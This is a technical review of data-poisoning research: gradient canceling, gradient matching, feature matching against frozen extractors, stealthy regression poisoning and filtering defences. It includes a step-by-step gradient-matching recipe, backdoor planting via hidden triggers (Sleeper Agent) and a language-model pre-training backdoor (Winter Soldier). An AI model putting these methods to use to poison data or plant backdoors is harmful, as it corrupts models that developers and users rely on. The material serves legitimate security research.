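For given centroids, this is also an L2 limit, but it is measured from one centre per class instead of from each original image, so it is a much weaker guarantee of realism. The centroid of all the handwritten 3s in MNIST is a grey blur, unlike any digit a person wrote, yet it passes because its distance is zero. Koh and colleagues note that an example can satisfy such a rule and still look anomalous to a human expert.

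Suya and colleagues prove a limit on the harm that poison from a feasible set can do to a linear classifier. They measure the set's width in the direction of the cleanly trained weights w_c:

Size(C) = max w_c·x − min w_c·x, over all x in the set C.

With a poisoning ratio of ε_d, the error of the poisoned model is then at most

L(w_c; μ) + ε_d ℓ(Size(C)),

where ℓ(s) is the loss on an example that is a distance s on the wrong side of the boundary, measured on the same scale. The argument is short. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so the poisoned model's total can't exceed what the clean model would have had on the same data. If the clean boundary passes through the feasible set, no poisoned example can be farther on the wrong side of it than the set's width.

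For a support vector machine without regularisation, ℓ(s) = 1 + s, where s is the width. With a clean loss of 0.05, a poisoning ratio of 0.03 and a width of 2, the error can't exceed 0.05 + 0.03 × 3 = 0.14. With a width of 100, the bound is 3.08, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

They tested the idea on the Enron emails with two filters, the centroid rule and a similar rule that measures distance only along the line between the two centroids. The strongest attack raised the test error from 2.9% to 34.8% without the filters, and from 3.2% to 28.8% with them. The filters made the feasible set roughly ten times narrower relative to the gap between the classes, but reduced the increase in error by only about a fifth. The set's width limits the worst-case damage, but a narrower set may still allow a damaging attack.

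### Trading damage against detection

An attacker who doesn't know which filter the victim uses can include a general estimate of the risk of detection in the objective. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, do this for models that predict a number. Their attack has no target parameters. It differentiates through training to find poison that maximises

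α L(validation; w\*) − (1 − α) R(ν),

where w\* is the model that results from training on the poisoned data, R is the detection risk and α is a weight between 0 and 1. At α = 1, the attacker cares only about damage. For any positive α, dividing the objective by α shows that R has a penalty weight of (1 − α)/α, which is 1 at α = 0.5 and 9 at α = 0.1.

They define R using two copies of the clean model, one shifted up by σ and the other shifted down by σ, where σ is the typical size of the clean model's errors. R is the product of the poison's losses under the two copies. For a single poisoned point at a vertical distance e from the clean model's prediction, this works out as

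R = ¼(e² − σ²)².

| Distance e | 0 | σ | 2σ | 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, in units of σ⁴ | 0.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 16 |

The risk is lowest for a point whose error is about as large as an ordinary clean point's, and it rises steeply for larger errors. An attacker can therefore bias the model by using many points that each have an ordinary error.

The damage and the risk can differ greatly in scale, which makes α hard to interpret. In a synthetic example without rescaling, the poisoned points were outliers at α = 1 but were already among the clean data at α = 0.6. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore divide each term by a reference value, so the points move inwards gradually as α falls. After each step, the attack also clips inputs and labels to their allowed ranges.

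They tested linear regression on four datasets, covering loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances, and small neural networks on the first two. The poisoned share went up to 45% (ε_d ≈ 0.82), far more than the 3% common in work on classifiers. They argue that such shares are realistic when the data come from many sensors with the same vulnerability, because compromising more of them takes little extra effort.

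Without any defence, prediction error rose with α, so stealthier poison did less damage, but it was also much harder to filter out. At α = 0.1, linear regression had a larger error with most of the tested defences than with none.

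## What do the constraints cost when the feature extractor is frozen?

Many developers download a pre-trained feature extractor, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers called features, and train only a small linear classifier on those features. Lu and colleagues tested gradient canceling in this setting in 2024. With three poisoned images per hundred clean ones and no limits on the inputs, the attack lowered accuracy by 29.54 points in one setup and 39.35 in another. When the poisoned images had to stay close to real ones, the drops shrank to 2.50 and 4.40 points. The researchers could easily find features that cancel the gradient, but they struggled to find natural-looking images that produce those features.

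### The two setups

The attacker cannot change the frozen extractor. As in the standard setting, they know the model and the clean data and can only add examples. Here, they add them to the data used to train the linear classifier, or head.

Both extractors learned from unlabelled images through contrastive learning, which makes the features of two altered copies of an image, such as two crops, similar to each other and unlike those of other images.

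In the setup that Lu and colleagues call fine-tuning, the extractor is a ResNet-18 trained on the CIFAR-10 images without labels, and the head is trained on the same images with labels. (Elsewhere, fine-tuning usually means that the extractor's weights change too.) In the transfer setup, the extractor is a larger ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and the head is trained on CIFAR-10. With clean data, the heads reach 89.71% and 93.03% accuracy, respectively.

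Freezing the extractor removes one of the attacker's difficulties. The training loss is convex in the head's weights, so canceling the gradient is enough to make the target a minimum. The attacker can also adjust far more pixel values than the head has weights. The ResNet-18 produces 512 features per image, so a head for ten classes has 5,120 weights, excluding biases. A 3% budget is 1,500 images, which contain 4.6 million pixel values.

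The targets come from a single step of GradPC on the head alone. They lower accuracy by 36.56 points in fine-tuning and 43.64 in transfer.

### The collapse

The constrained attack uses both clipping and the distance penalty, with β = 1. The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points, with TGDA under the same constraints for comparison.

| Setup and attack | ε_d = 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
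| Fine-tuning, canceling, unconstrained | 29.54 | 36.06 | 36.56 | 36.56 |
| Fine-tuning, canceling, constrained | 2.50 | 2.66 | 9.41 | 14.38 |
| Fine-tuning, TGDA, unconstrained | 4.28 | 5.45 | 13.16 | 19.33 |
| Fine-tuning, TGDA, constrained | 2.19 | 2.26 | 6.04 | 11.05 |
| Transfer, canceling, unconstrained | 39.35 | 40.19 | 42.99 | 43.55 |
| Transfer, canceling, constrained | 4.40 | 5.59 | 13.51 | 16.98 |
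| Transfer, TGDA, unconstrained | 5.19 | 6.06 | 14.29 | 20.10 |
| Transfer, TGDA, constrained | 3.32 | 3.59 | 7.78 | 13.06 |

At ε_d = 0.03, the constraints removed about 90% of gradient canceling's damage in both setups. They still removed about 60% at ε_d = 1.

The unconstrained attack relied on extreme inputs. In the fine-tuning setup, it produced noise-like images with values about 100 times larger than normal at ε_d = 0.03. In the transfer setup, the values were about 290 times larger than normal at the same budget and 14 times larger at ε_d = 1.

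Gradient canceling's large lead over TGDA depended on those inputs too. Under constraints at ε_d = 0.03, it led by only 0.31 points in fine-tuning (31 of the 10,000 test images) and 1.08 points in transfer. Its lead was clearer at large budgets.

The constraints were slightly looser than they sound. *SaTML Rebuttal*, Lu and colleagues' replies to the reviewers at the conference that published the study, gives the clipping range as −2.4291 to 2.7537, the smallest and largest values in the clean data after a standard rescaling of the colours. But each colour channel is rescaled differently, so using a single range for all three lets some pixels fall outside the range an image file can store, by up to about 5% of that range.

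Lu and colleagues conclude that realistic poison is much harder to make for a frozen extractor than for a network trained from scratch. They compare the 27 points lost here with a loss of about 10 points in their earlier experiments. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier experiments with clipping used MNIST and had no distance penalty. The newer results also don't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of clipping.

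The unconstrained noise also works mainly on the extractor it was made for, so an attacker who guesses the wrong extractor does much less damage. *SaTML Rebuttal* reports that poison made for a ResNet-18 lowered the accuracy of its head by 29.54 points, but lowered accuracy by only 6.23 points with a pre-trained ResNet-50.

### Splitting the problem in two

A poisoned image affects the head only through its features. For an image x with features f(x), the gradient with respect to the head's weights is

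f(x) (p − y)ᵀ,

where p is the list of predicted class probabilities and y is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Any image with the same features and label has the same gradient, whatever it looks like.

Lu and colleagues therefore treat the poisoned features, ζ, as unknowns of their own. If the features had to equal f(ν) exactly, this would be the original problem in a different notation. They replace that requirement with a penalty and minimise

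½‖g(μ) + ε_d g(ζ)‖² + (γ/2)‖f(ν) − ζ‖² + (β/2)‖ν − μ′‖²,

where g(ζ) is the average gradient of the poisoned features at the target, and μ′ is again the set of starting images. The first term measures how well the features cancel the clean gradient. The weight γ sets the cost of a mismatch between those features and the features of the actual images, and β sets the cost of changing the images.

The attacker can then alternate, adjusting the features with the images fixed and the images with the features fixed. In the experiments, Lu and colleagues made only one pass. They found the features and then looked for images to match. The search for features was therefore not limited to those an image could have.

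### Canceling in feature space

The search for features is ordinary gradient canceling, with the clean images' features as the clean data. It worked almost perfectly. If an attacker could insert features directly, a budget of ε_d = 0.03 would lower accuracy by 36.61 points in fine-tuning, compared with 36.71 for the target. In transfer, the figures were 43.02 and 43.50. (These targets differ slightly from the earlier ones because Lu and colleagues computed them separately in feature space.)

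In fine-tuning, the poisoned features were only about 4 times larger than normal at ε_d = 0.03 and within the normal range once ε_d reached 0.2. Some growth is unavoidable at small budgets, as with the raw inputs of a linear classifier. The length of p − y is at most √2, so at ε_d = 0.03 some feature vector must be at least about 24 times as long as the clean gradient.

Inserting features directly is not a realistic attack, because the victim collects images and computes the features itself. Lu and colleagues use the result as an intermediate step and as a measure of what an attacker could gain with a perfect method of turning features back into images.

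### Training a decoder

One way to turn features into images is to train a second network, a decoder, to reverse the extractor. The extractor stays frozen while the decoder learns to reproduce clean images from their features.

A plain decoder produced poor reconstructions that lacked fine detail. Lu and colleagues suggest that an extractor trained by contrastive learning may not be well suited to reconstruction. This is plausible because contrastive learning trains an extractor to ignore details that differ between two altered copies of an image.

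Adding skip connections made the reconstructions excellent. They pass the outputs of the extractor's intermediate layers directly to the decoder, which then has much more detail to work from.

The skip connections, however, weakened the attack. The decoder received the poisoned features, but the intermediate outputs still came from the clean starting image and largely determined the decoder's output. The resulting images looked harmless and had normal pixel values, but their features were far from the desired ones, at a squared distance of about 150. At ε_d = 0.03, the images lowered accuracy by 4.22 points in fine-tuning and 5.11 in transfer. These drops were larger than those from constrained gradient canceling, but far smaller than the poisoned features themselves could cause.

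### Matching the features directly

The other method, feature matching, needs no decoder. It adjusts the pixels themselves to minimise

(γ/2)‖f(ν) − ζ‖² + (β/2)‖ν − μ′‖².

Each of 2,000 rounds takes a gradient step that moves the images' features closer to ζ, then the proximal step, which pulls the images back towards their starting points. Lu and colleagues adapted the procedure from feature collision, a targeted attack that Shafahi and colleagues published in 2018. Feature collision alters one image until its features resemble those of a chosen test image.

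Splitting the problem lets the attacker work on each of the 1,500 images separately, since in feature matching each image has its own features to match. In direct gradient canceling, the best change to one image depends on all the others, because only their average gradient matters.

The feature-space search often moves a poisoned feature vector far from the features of the clean image where the search began. When matching an image to each poisoned vector, Lu and colleagues therefore start from the clean training image with the closest features. This made the matching faster and more accurate.

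The poison also takes its label from the new starting image, so that it doesn't look mislabelled. But the gradient depends on the label through p − y. If the feature-space search labelled an example as a cat and the closest clean image is a dog, the poison won't have the gradient the attack needs, even if its features match perfectly. This may account for some of the damage lost between feature space and real images.

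### What β controls

A one-pixel example shows how the penalty limits the match. Suppose the extractor multiplies the pixel by s, so that s measures how sensitive the feature is to the image. With γ = 1, minimising the matching objective closes a fraction

s² / (s² + β)

of the gap between the starting feature and the desired one.

| Sensitivity s | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
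| 2 | 94% | 98% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 71% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 9% | 17% |

A feature that responds strongly to the pixel is easy to match at any of these settings. A feature with s = 0.1 hardly moves, and closing its gap completely would require a pixel change ten times as large as the gap. Lowering β helps most with these insensitive features, but it does so by allowing much larger changes to the image.

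The fine-tuning results at ε_d = 0.03 show the same trade-off. The last column of the table, taken from *SaTML Rebuttal*, gives the accuracy drop after the victim applies Sever, a defence that removes the training points with the most unusual gradients.

| Attack | Size of values, relative to normal | Accuracy drop | Drop after Sever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canceling, unconstrained | about 100× | 29.54 | 1.10 |
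| Canceling, constrained | 1× | 2.50 | 1.30 |
| Feature matching, β = 0.25 | 1× | 6.30 | 5.60 |
| Feature matching, β = 0.1 | 3× | 12.44 | – |
| Feature matching, β = 0.05 | 5.5× | 14.37 | 3.39 |

At β = 0.25, feature matching lowered accuracy two and a half times as much as constrained gradient canceling, while keeping pixel values in the normal range. Across the four budgets, it lowered accuracy by 3.80 to 6.16 points more. For comparison, error-minimising noise, which slightly alters every training image, lowered accuracy by 7.55 points in the same setup.

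Lower values of β did more damage, but the noise in the images was easy to see at β = 0.1 and 0.05. Filtering the data with Sever reversed the ranking, so that the unconstrained attack went from the most damaging to the least and β = 0.25 did more damage than β = 0.05. An attacker who expects the victim to filter the data would therefore do better with the tighter constraint.

The comparison with constrained gradient canceling has a weakness, because Lu and colleagues tried several penalty weights for feature matching but report only β = 1 for the direct attack. The two attacks' weights aren't comparable either, since each is set against a different main term. A lighter penalty, with clipping still in place, might have narrowed the gap. In *SaTML Rebuttal*, they acknowledge that the two attacks' image changes are hard to compare directly, and offer the Sever results as an indirect comparison.

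### A few abnormal images in transfer

Feature matching seemed to do much better in transfer. At ε_d = 0.03 and β = 0.25, it lowered accuracy by 21.53 points, about half the drop that the features alone achieved. At β = 0.1, it lowered accuracy by 33.45 points.

Most of this damage came from a small number of images. Lu and colleagues found that 181 of the 1,500 poisoned images at β = 0.25, and 274 at β = 0.1, had abnormally large pixel values. This is possible because the penalty sets no hard limit.

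They then removed the abnormal images and retrained the head. The drop at β = 0.25 shrank from 21.53 to 7.21 points, so removing 12% of the poison eliminated two thirds of the damage. At β = 0.1, the drop shrank from 33.45 to 6.65 points, slightly less than the drop under the stricter penalty.

The abnormal images alone probably did not cause all the damage, since removing them also upsets the gradient balance for the rest. 7.21 is still the fairer figure to compare with the 4.40 points of constrained gradient canceling. The transfer results for feature matching at larger budgets reach 42.34 points at ε_d = 1 and β = 0.25. These results include any abnormal images, so they probably overstate what realistic poison can do.

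### Other extractors and datasets

Lu and colleagues repeated the transfer experiments with other extractors and tasks. The extractors included a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and the image half of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The tasks included CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and PatchCamelyon, which involves detecting cancer in tissue scans. All results are accuracy drops at ε_d = 0.03, and the last column excludes abnormal images.

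| Extractor and task | Clean accuracy | Canceling, unconstrained | Canceling, constrained | Feature space | Feature matching, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 93.03% | 39.35 | 4.40 | 43.02 | 7.21 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 98.90% | 40.12 | 4.28 | 46.51 | 6.33 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 41.20 | 4.39 | 42.99 | 7.05 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 79.90% | 36.78 | 3.29 | 37.99 | 6.69 |
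| ResNet-50, PatchCamelyon | 79.12% | 49.05 | 11.03 | 50.00 | 15.33 |

In every row, canceling in feature space comes close to the target, constraints remove most of the damage, and feature matching recovers 2 to 4.3 points of it. The vision transformer had by far the best clean accuracy but was about as vulnerable as the ResNet-50. More poison didn't change feature matching's advantage on the transformer much. At ε_d = 1, feature matching lowered accuracy by 19.27 points, compared with 17.66 for constrained gradient canceling.

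These results don't seem to depend on contrastive learning either. *SaTML Rebuttal* mentions early tests with Inception-V3, an older pre-trained classifier, that led to the same findings.

PatchCamelyon stands out because even constrained poison lowered accuracy by 11 to 15 points. Lu's thesis attributes this vulnerability to the large difference between everyday photographs and medical scans, and warns that poisoning could cut tumour-detection accuracy by up to 50 points if developers take no precautions. Guessing between the two classes would be right about 50% of the time, so a 50-point drop would leave the classifier well below chance.

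The difference between photographs and scans may well matter, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The PatchCamelyon head also had two classes instead of ten or a hundred, and was trained on 5,000 images instead of 50,000. The study's broader conclusion that transfer is more vulnerable than fine-tuning has the same problem, because the two setups also differ in the extractor's size, its training method and the number of features it produces.

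### Why the images are hard to find

Lu and colleagues call the difficulty surprising, because small changes to an image can greatly alter a network's features. Attacks that fool a trained classifier with imperceptible noise rely on this sensitivity.

One likely explanation is that those attacks can use whichever features are easiest to change. In the one-pixel example, they would choose the feature with s = 2. Gradient canceling instead specifies a complete feature vector for each image, including features that barely respond to small changes to the image. Some of these vectors may not correspond to any image. For instance, a standard ResNet's features are never negative, because it sets negative values to zero before averaging, but the feature-space objective allows negative features.

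Feature collision is easier because the attacker tries to match the features of a real test image. Attackers can use it against frozen extractors, and Xu and colleagues include it in their tests of targeted attacks. *SaTML Rebuttal* points out that Shafahi and colleagues found feature collision more effective against a frozen extractor than against a network trained in full. Lu and colleagues report the opposite for indiscriminate attacks.

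In a 2025 thesis, Lu still describes the difficulty of inverting features as a question that deserves more study. Lu also applies feature matching to a different problem, hiding copyrighted pictures in the training data of image generators. Many of these generators compress each training image with a frozen encoder. Lu altered ordinary images until their compressed versions resembled that of a chosen picture, then checked whether a tool that learns a concept from a few examples could recover the hidden picture.

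How well this worked depended on the starting image. Lu could hide a letter "A" in ordinary photographs of a water bottle. Hiding van Gogh's *Sunflowers* required a starting image that shared the painting's colours, which Lu made by blurring the painting and drawing a simple house on top. The same house on a white background didn't work.

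## How does gradient canceling differ from gradient matching, and which does more damage?

Gradient matching is the attack most similar to gradient canceling. In both, the attacker fixes a set of weights and adjusts the poisoned inputs until their average gradient at those weights matches a chosen target. Canceling uses the weights of a bad model and needs the poison to offset the clean data's gradient, while matching usually uses the weights of a good model and needs the poison to push training in a harmful direction. When Lu, Kamath and Yu compared the two at a poisoning ratio of 0.03, canceling lowered overall accuracy two to seven times as much as matching. However, the two attacks may not have had the same limits on their inputs.

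### Imitating one mislabelled image

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues developed gradient matching as a targeted attack in *Witches' Brew* (2020). They give the example of a security system that classifies images of luggage. The attacker wants the system to label one particular bag as safe, but can only make slight changes to a small fraction of the training images, and can't change the labels or the image of the bag.

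With no restrictions, the attacker would add the picture of the bag to the training data with the label "safe". Training would then reduce the adversarial loss, the loss on the bag's image with that wrong label. Since the attacker can't do this, they alter other images so that training on them moves the weights in the same way.

Ideally, the poison gradient would equal the gradient of the adversarial loss at every set of weights that training passes through. Geiping and colleagues consider this infeasible because the lengths of gradients vary so much during training. They therefore match only the direction, by minimising

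1 − ⟨a, g(ν)⟩ / (‖a‖ ‖g(ν)‖).

Here a is the gradient of the adversarial loss and g(ν) is the average poison gradient, both computed at the weights of a cleanly trained model. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

The attack works as follows:

1. Train or download a clean model and compute a.
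2. Choose some training images that already have the label the attacker wants for the target, and add small random changes.
3. Randomly shift, crop or flip the images, as the victim's training probably will.
4. Adjust the pixels to increase the cosine similarity, and clip any change that exceeds the limit.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 250 rounds.
6. Restart from new random changes, eight times in all, and keep the poison with the highest similarity.

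Against a victim that augmented its images in this way, poison made with step 3 succeeded 91.25% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 32.5% for poison made without it.

After step 1, the attacker only has to process the poisoned images. Poisoning ImageNet took less than four hours on a GPU. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison, an earlier attack that differentiates through a few training steps on many models, would have taken more than 500 GPU days.

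### Why direction can be enough

Suppose a training step moves the weights by −α∇L, where L is the loss on all the training data and α is the step size. Let φ be the angle between ∇L and a. To first order, the step lowers the adversarial loss by α‖∇L‖‖a‖ cos φ. Curvature can offset this by at most ½Kα²‖∇L‖², where K limits how quickly the adversarial gradient changes. The adversarial loss therefore falls whenever

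α < 2‖a‖ cos φ / (K‖∇L‖).

Geiping and colleagues state a result of this kind. They add that if the cosine also stays above some fixed positive number, the adversarial gradient shrinks to zero. (Their printed condition has the two lengths the other way up, which must be a mistake, since it would allow larger steps when ∇L is large and overshooting is most likely.)

The gradient-matching result requires the gradient of the whole training set to stay aligned with the adversarial gradient throughout training. The paper acknowledges that this is a strong assumption. The attacker aligns the gradients only at the clean model's weights, and most of the training set is clean. In a test on a ResNet-18, the average similarity between the adversarial gradient and the training gradients stayed positive in every epoch when the data contained poison. With clean data alone, it turned negative after the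 first phase of training.

### How well the targeted attack works

Geiping and colleagues tested gradient matching on CIFAR-10 by altering 1% of the training images by at most 16/255 per pixel value. The attack succeeded 90% of the time against a ResNet-18, over ten target images and eight retrained models for each. MetaPoison succeeded 42.5% of the time, and feature collision 1.25%. On a benchmark with a tighter limit of 8/255, gradient matching succeeded 45% of the time.

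On ImageNet, altering 0.05% of the images by at most 8/255 produced an 80% success rate against a ResNet-18. Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains models without revealing how. With 0.1% of the images altered by up to 32/255, the attacker's label was the model's top prediction in one of five runs and among its top five predictions in all five.

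Xu and colleagues, who include all three developers of gradient canceling, repeated the CIFAR-10 attack on a larger scale. They took 100 test images of planes and tried to induce each of the nine wrong labels, with eight trials per attack and a 1% budget. The average success rate was 78.94%. About 59% of the attacks succeeded in every trial, but 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials.

These success rates are not comparable with the accuracy drops for gradient canceling, since each success changes only one prediction.

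### Reversing the loss

An attacker can't easily lower overall accuracy by running many targeted attacks at once. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data* that some targeted attacks alter up to 10% of the training data to change a single prediction, and often fail with more than a handful of targets. Their own method instead matches the gradient of a loss that rewards errors on all the clean data.

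If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, the ordinary loss is ℓ = −log p. Fowl and colleagues use the reversed loss

J = −log(1 − p),

which is small when the model is wrong. By the chain rule, the gradients of the two losses on any example satisfy

∇J = −(p / (1 − p)) ∇ℓ.

The reversed gradient therefore points opposite to the ordinary one, but its relative length depends on the model's confidence. The two are equally long at p = 0.5, and the reversed gradient is 99 times as long at p = 0.99. This change in length is essential because the ordinary gradients add up to almost zero at the clean model's weights, so changing only their signs would leave almost nothing to match.

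Fowl and colleagues wanted to let companies publish images that competitors can't usefully train on, so they altered every image in the training set. On CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 8/255, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from 93.16% to 36.83%. Random noise with the same limit lowered accuracy only to 90.52%. The damage also depended on how the victim trained its model. Under a different procedure, accuracy was 55.34% with the same limit. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 65.70% to 37.58%, and to 27.49% with a limit of 16/255.

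Gradient matching also works when the attacker alters each image separately, because the gradient to match stays the same throughout. Canceling is harder to split up this way. In a test of matching that used only 10% of the data to train the attacker's model and estimate the gradient, altering the images separately lowered accuracy to 36.42%, compared with 44.09% when altering them together.

Fowl and colleagues altered the whole training set, so no clean images counteracted the poison. If most of the data stay clean, each clean example's gradient directly opposes its reversed version. This probably helps explain why reversed-loss matching does much less damage when only a small share of the data is poisoned.

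### Backdoors and language models

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl et al., 2021) used gradient matching to plant a backdoor. The attacker wants the model to misclassify images of one class, such as dogs, whenever they contain a small coloured patch. To do this, the attacker matches the average gradient over training images from that class with the patch added and the wrong label attached. The poisoned images themselves don't contain the patch, so inspecting them doesn't reveal it.

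The basic attack succeeded on 33.95% of patched CIFAR-10 images, with 1% of the training data altered by at most 16/255. Souri and colleagues then improved it by poisoning the images with the largest gradients and by retraining the attacker's model on the current poison four times during the search. Choosing images this way alone raised the success rate to 63.49%, retraining alone raised it to 59.42%, and both together raised it to 85.27%. Accuracy on images without the patch fell only from 92.31% to 92.16%.

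Retraining helps gradient matching because poison designed for a clean model may stop working once training on it changes the model. Gradient canceling has no retraining step because the attacker wants the weights to stay at w.

*Winter Soldier* (2025) applied gradient matching to the pre-training of language models. The attacker wants the model to learn a secret response to a secret prompt without the pair ever appearing in the training data, so they create other text whose gradient resembles that of the pair.

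Text is harder to optimise than images because it consists of discrete tokens (words or parts of words), which can't change by a small amount. The attack uses Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces each token with adjustable probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Random noise makes the result behave like a sampled token, but the attacker can still compute how a small change in the probabilities affects the match.

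### Right direction, wrong length

The better of two poisons for gradient matching can be the worse one for gradient canceling. In the earlier example, the clean gradient at the target weights has length 2 and points east, and the attacker adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. Exact canceling therefore needs a poison gradient of length 20 pointing west. The table compares two imperfect candidates, with each gradient written as (east, north).

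| Poison gradient | Cosine similarity with due west | Clean gradient plus 0.1 × poison gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (−5, 0) | 1 | (1.5, 0) |
| (−20, 3) | 0.989 | (0, 0.3) |

Suppose the clean gradient is (20, 0). An attacker who compares only directions prefers the poison gradient (−5, 0) to (−20, 3), because (−5, 0) points exactly opposite the clean gradient. But it leaves three quarters of the clean gradient in place, so training still moves away from the target in the same direction, only more slowly. The poison gradient (−20, 3) is slightly misaligned but cancels 85% of the clean gradient's length.

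Canceling is in fact a form of gradient matching that also takes length into account. Its objective is equal to

(ε_d² / 2) ‖g(ν) − t‖², where t = −g(μ)/ε_d.

The attacker therefore matches the gradient t, using squared distance instead of cosine similarity. Geiping and colleagues also tried squared distance in their targeted attack. It worked better on some small, thin networks, but they used cosine similarity for their main experiments.

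The methods differ in other ways too:

| | Canceling | Targeted matching | Reversed-loss matching | Backdoor matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights used | Bad target model | Clean model | Clean model | Clean model, then retrained on the poison |
| Gradient to match | Opposite of the clean gradient, scaled by 1/ε_d | One test image with a wrong label | Reversed loss on the clean data | Patched images with a wrong label |
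| Length matters | Yes | No | No | No |
| Usual amount of poison | 3 to 100 added per 100 clean | Up to 1% altered | All images altered | Up to 1% altered |
| Usual pixel limit | None in the main tests | 8/255 to 32/255 | 4/255 to 16/255 | 8/255 to 16/255 |
| Theoretical result | Exact canceling makes the target stationary | Adversarial loss falls while gradients stay aligned | None | None |

Neither theoretical result guarantees that retraining a neural network will produce the model the attacker wants, though canceling does guarantee this in linear regression. When Lu and colleagues ran both attacks on synthetic regression data, matching led to different weights at each poisoning ratio, while canceling always produced its target. Matching has no target weights, so this isn't a failure, but it does make the outcome harder to predict.

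### The direct comparison

Lu and colleagues adapted gradient matching to indiscriminate poisoning by using the reversed loss, and compared it with gradient canceling and TGDA. They tested three models on MNIST, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-34 on TinyImageNet (a 200-class set of small images). They used poisoning ratios of 0.03, 0.1 and 1, and retrained the model from scratch for each attack.

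The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points, first at a ratio of 0.03 and then at 1. The GradPC column gives the drop when the attacker overwrites the model's weights with the target weights from gradient canceling.

| Model | GradPC | Canceling | Matching | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 70.87 | 22.97 → 67.01 | 3.33 → 12.13 | 2.79 → 8.97 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 20.03 | 6.10 → 12.05 | 2.82 → 4.03 | 1.50 → 5.49 |
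| MNIST, convolutional | 24.78 | 9.55 → 23.80 | 2.01 → 6.94 | 1.11 → 4.76 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.69 | 13.73 → 18.33 | 6.01 → 9.80 | 5.54 → 17.21 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 24.77 | 13.22 → 20.15 | 5.53 → 10.85 | 4.42 → 14.33 |

Gradient canceling did the most damage in every case. GradPC gives a rough upper limit on the damage canceling can do, and at a ratio of 1, canceling came within five points of that limit on four of the five models. The limit doesn't apply to gradient matching or TGDA, because neither targets the weights GradPC produces.

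Gradient matching gained little from extra poison on the larger networks. On CIFAR-10, raising the poison ratio from 0.03 to 1 increased matching's accuracy drop by only 3.79 points, compared with 11.67 points for TGDA. At a ratio of 1, TGDA did more damage than matching on three of the five models. It also came close to gradient canceling on CIFAR-10, so canceling's advantage over TGDA on that dataset was mostly at small ratios.

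Lu and colleagues report only one result per setting. Canceling's lead over matching on CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 0.03 is probably too large to be chance. The difference between matching and TGDA in the same test is 0.47 points, or 47 of the 10,000 test images, and could easily be noise.

### Did the attacks have the same limits?

The comparison may favour canceling because its main experiments put no limit on pixel values. Lu and colleagues describe matching as a search for poison close to the clean data, but they don't give the pixel limit for the matching runs. If they kept the small limits from the original matching work, canceling could use extreme images that matching could not.

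Separate tests of canceling with clipping allow a partial comparison with matching on MNIST. At a poisoning ratio of 0.03, clipped canceling still did more damage than matching to all three models, but its lead on the fully connected network was only 0.43 points (3.25 against 2.82).

Even clipped canceling had far more freedom than matching, which usually can't change any pixel value by more than 16/255, or about 6% of the valid range. Lu and colleagues didn't test canceling under such a limit, but it could greatly reduce the damage. In their frozen-extractor tests, keeping the poison close to real images removed about 90% of canceling's damage at a ratio of 0.03. Those tests didn't include matching.

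The comparison may also have understated the damage gradient matching can do, because it used Geiping and colleagues' method without the image selection and repeated retraining that more than doubled the backdoor attack's success rate. It isn't clear how much either technique would help an attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy.

### An independent test of canceling

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* reports the only independent test covered here, in which gradient canceling lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by less than one point. Lu and colleagues reported a larger drop, and the metagradient paper attributes the difference to its own requirement for valid pixels.

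That requirement may not explain the whole difference. The damage fell by more than 90%, from 13.73 points to less than one, which is far more than clipping reduced it on MNIST. Clipping might matter more on CIFAR-10, but the two tests also used different training procedures.

The paper's own attack lowered accuracy much more, by about 14 points, but on a training procedure that the researchers had modified to make the attack easier to optimise. When they trained a standard model on the same poison, accuracy still fell by 10.2 points, from 92.8% to 82.6%. This attack could also change the poisoned examples' labels, which Lu and colleagues kept fixed for gradient canceling.

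Canceling's drop of less than one point is also smaller than the 6.01 points that Lu and colleagues measured for matching at a similar budget. Matching might therefore do more damage than canceling on CIFAR-10 if both had to use valid images. But the two figures come from different experiments, and the metagradient study did not test matching.

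## Which other attacks make training stall or its gradient vanish?

Gradient canceling makes the total gradient zero at one set of weights that the attacker chooses before training. Gradient inversion and error-minimising noise also interfere with the gradient, but neither aims at particular weights. In gradient inversion, the attacker adds new poisoned data at every training step to push that step in a harmful or useless direction. With error-minimising noise, the attacker slightly alters every training image so that the images soon produce almost no gradient.

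### Sending gradients and sending data

Gradient inversion grew out of research on distributed learning, in which many computers each compute a gradient on their own data and a central server averages the results. A malicious participant can send the server any list of numbers. If 99 honest gradients average g, a hundredth participant who sends −199g changes the average to −g, and the server updates the model in the direction that increases the loss.

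An attacker who can only supply data has less freedom, because the gradient has to come from an example. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable values, while a network can have millions of weights, so most gradients don't correspond to any image.

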